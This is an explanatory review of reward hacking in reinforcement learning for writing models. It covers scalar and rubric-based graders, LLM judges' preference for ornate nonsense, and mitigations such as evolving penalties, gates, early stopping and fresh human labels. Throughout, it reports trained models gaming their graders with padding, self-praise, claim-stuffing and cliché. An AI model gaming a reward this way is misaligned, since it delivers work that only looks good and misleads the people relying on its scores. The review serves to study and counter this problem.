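Scalar reward models often reward padding and self-praise, which can spoil a story, for example when the author explains why a good ending works. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the base model trained on scalar scores wrote responses 45% longer than Writing-Zero's. About 22% of the scalar-trained model's text was unnecessary explanation, such as a note on how well the piece met the request, compared with under 5% for Writing-Zero and 10% for the model that had only learned from examples.

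A model trained with a rubric learns to write answers that the grader marks as meeting the criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each criterion. At intervals, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39% of these early in the medical training and 65% by the end. When a better checker, GPT-OSS-120B, was used instead of GPT-4o-mini, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

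The researchers sorted 53,447 such errors into three types, which were about equally common. The checker accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited the answer with something it didn't contain, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. All three could also occur in grading fiction. If a rubric asks for a clue that the ending later explains, a judge might wrongly give credit for a clue that the ending never explains.

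A better checker can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, strong judges preferred the trained model's answers only when they used the rubric, and preferred the original model's without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that criteria that check whether something is present encourage long answers full of claims. A story rubric that rewards sensory detail, subtext and a surprise could similarly produce a story crammed with all of them, though this study didn't include fiction.

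LLM judges seem to overrate ornate prose. In Heilig's tests, GPT models rated grand-sounding nonsense above plain sentences, though he didn't test what happens when a writing model is trained on those ratings. In a related case, WritingBench, which also relies on a language model's marks, gave a high score to a model that wrote gibberish. Scalar reward models can have a similar problem. Researchers training with LitBench's model had to add penalties, including one for dialogue that turns into a philosophical treatise.

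Heilig's results suggest a possible explanation for incoherent images in GPT-5's writing, such as the whisper that "embarrassed the chairs". If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on ratings from models with this preference, training would have made such images more common. This is only a hypothesis, because GPT-5's ratings show what it prefers as a judge but not which graders OpenAI used. Human raters could have had the same effect, since the non-experts in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study rated wordy AI stories as more creative than human ones. Or GPT-5 may have learned to favor odd imagery from its original training text, so that it both produces such imagery and rates it highly.

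To test this explanation, researchers could train one copy of a model on an LLM judge's verdicts and another on readers' choices. Readers could then mark the images that make no sense in stories by both copies and the original model. If only the copy trained on the judge's verdicts wrote more of these images than the original, the explanation would become much more plausible for GPT-5.

### Rule checks and mixed rewards

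A rule check can act as a gate, so that only drafts that pass receive their learned score. Suppose a story that breaks the word limit scores 3.0 and one that keeps to it scores 1.5. A half-point penalty would still leave the first story ahead, at 2.5, but a gate would reject it regardless of its score. Gates therefore suit firm requirements, but they catch only the faults they check for, and if every draft fails, the model learns nothing from that request. Neither Writing-Zero nor the storytelling system tested a gate on its stories, so the case for gates in fiction rests on this reasoning.

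There is better evidence for mixing a learned score with penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a method called Dynalize, which calculates the reward as

r = learned score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

In Dynalize, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent drafts every five training steps and looks for faults that the reward model seems to score highly. It can add one penalty at a time, and a smaller model checks every new draft against the current list of penalties. Dynalize drops a penalty once no sampled draft triggers it. RARE also changes its criteria during training, but it replaces those that every draft has met. For stories, Dynalize found 15 faults in 200 steps, including conflicts that grow to a cosmic scale (step 40) and padding by a chain of ever bigger revelations (step 180).

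With these penalties, the benchmark score ended at 60.5, compared with 54.8 for training on the reward model alone. That run peaked at 58.9, so stopping it at its best point would not have matched the result with penalties. However, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the stories. Two other judges confirmed the benefit in a parallel experiment on counselling but not in the one on fiction, and there is no human comparison yet. Some penalties also reflect taste, such as the one for overlong sentimental epilogues, which some readers enjoy.

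Stopping early is simpler, but the developer has to know when quality has peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the writing model produce answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as training succeeds. In four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The measure can show when a model has stopped learning a rubric, but not whether the rubric describes good writing.

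### Diversity terms and fresh labels

A diversity term adds reward for drafts that differ from the others. Comparing only drafts for the same request would miss much of the "galactic" problem, because that theme spread across requests, so a developer would also have to compare stories written to different prompts. If difference is measured by embedding distance, a model could earn the extra reward with disjointed text.

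Dynalize can't fully replace a diversity term, because it checks one story at a time and can't catch words that become tedious only when they recur across stories. The storytelling system comes closer by halving the reward for confident successes, which may slow the drift towards a single formula. But that adjustment depends on certainty about the next word, and the human comparison tested preference, so neither measures variety between stories. There is therefore no direct evidence here that diversity terms keep fiction varied without making it worse.

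A more basic problem is that the grader wasn't trained on the kind of text the model now writes. Fresh human labels address this. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If a developer splits training into k rounds and collects new labels for each, the final quality should rise by βd ln k, with β and d as in their curve. Each doubling of k would add the same amount. They derived this from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it.

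One attempt to retrain a grader failed. In the counselling experiment, the Dynalize researchers added about 15,000 pairs to the reward model's original 30,000, each made up of a clean response and one with a known fault. Accuracy on test pairs barely moved, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new counselling model on the corrected grader, quality again rose and then fell, mostly because new faults appeared. But the new labels came from the penalty checks and the old reward model's scores, not from human preferences. The researchers also corrected the grader only once, before a complete new run, instead of updating it as the counselling model changed.

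Ye and Benton's fine-tuned graders did well with new judgments collected during training, but those judgments came from a language model. The same approach could be tested with human readers, who would compare the writing model's latest stories every few dozen steps. The grader would then be retrained on their choices. A second run should collect the same number of comparisons before training starts, since otherwise any improvement could come from having more labels rather than newer ones.
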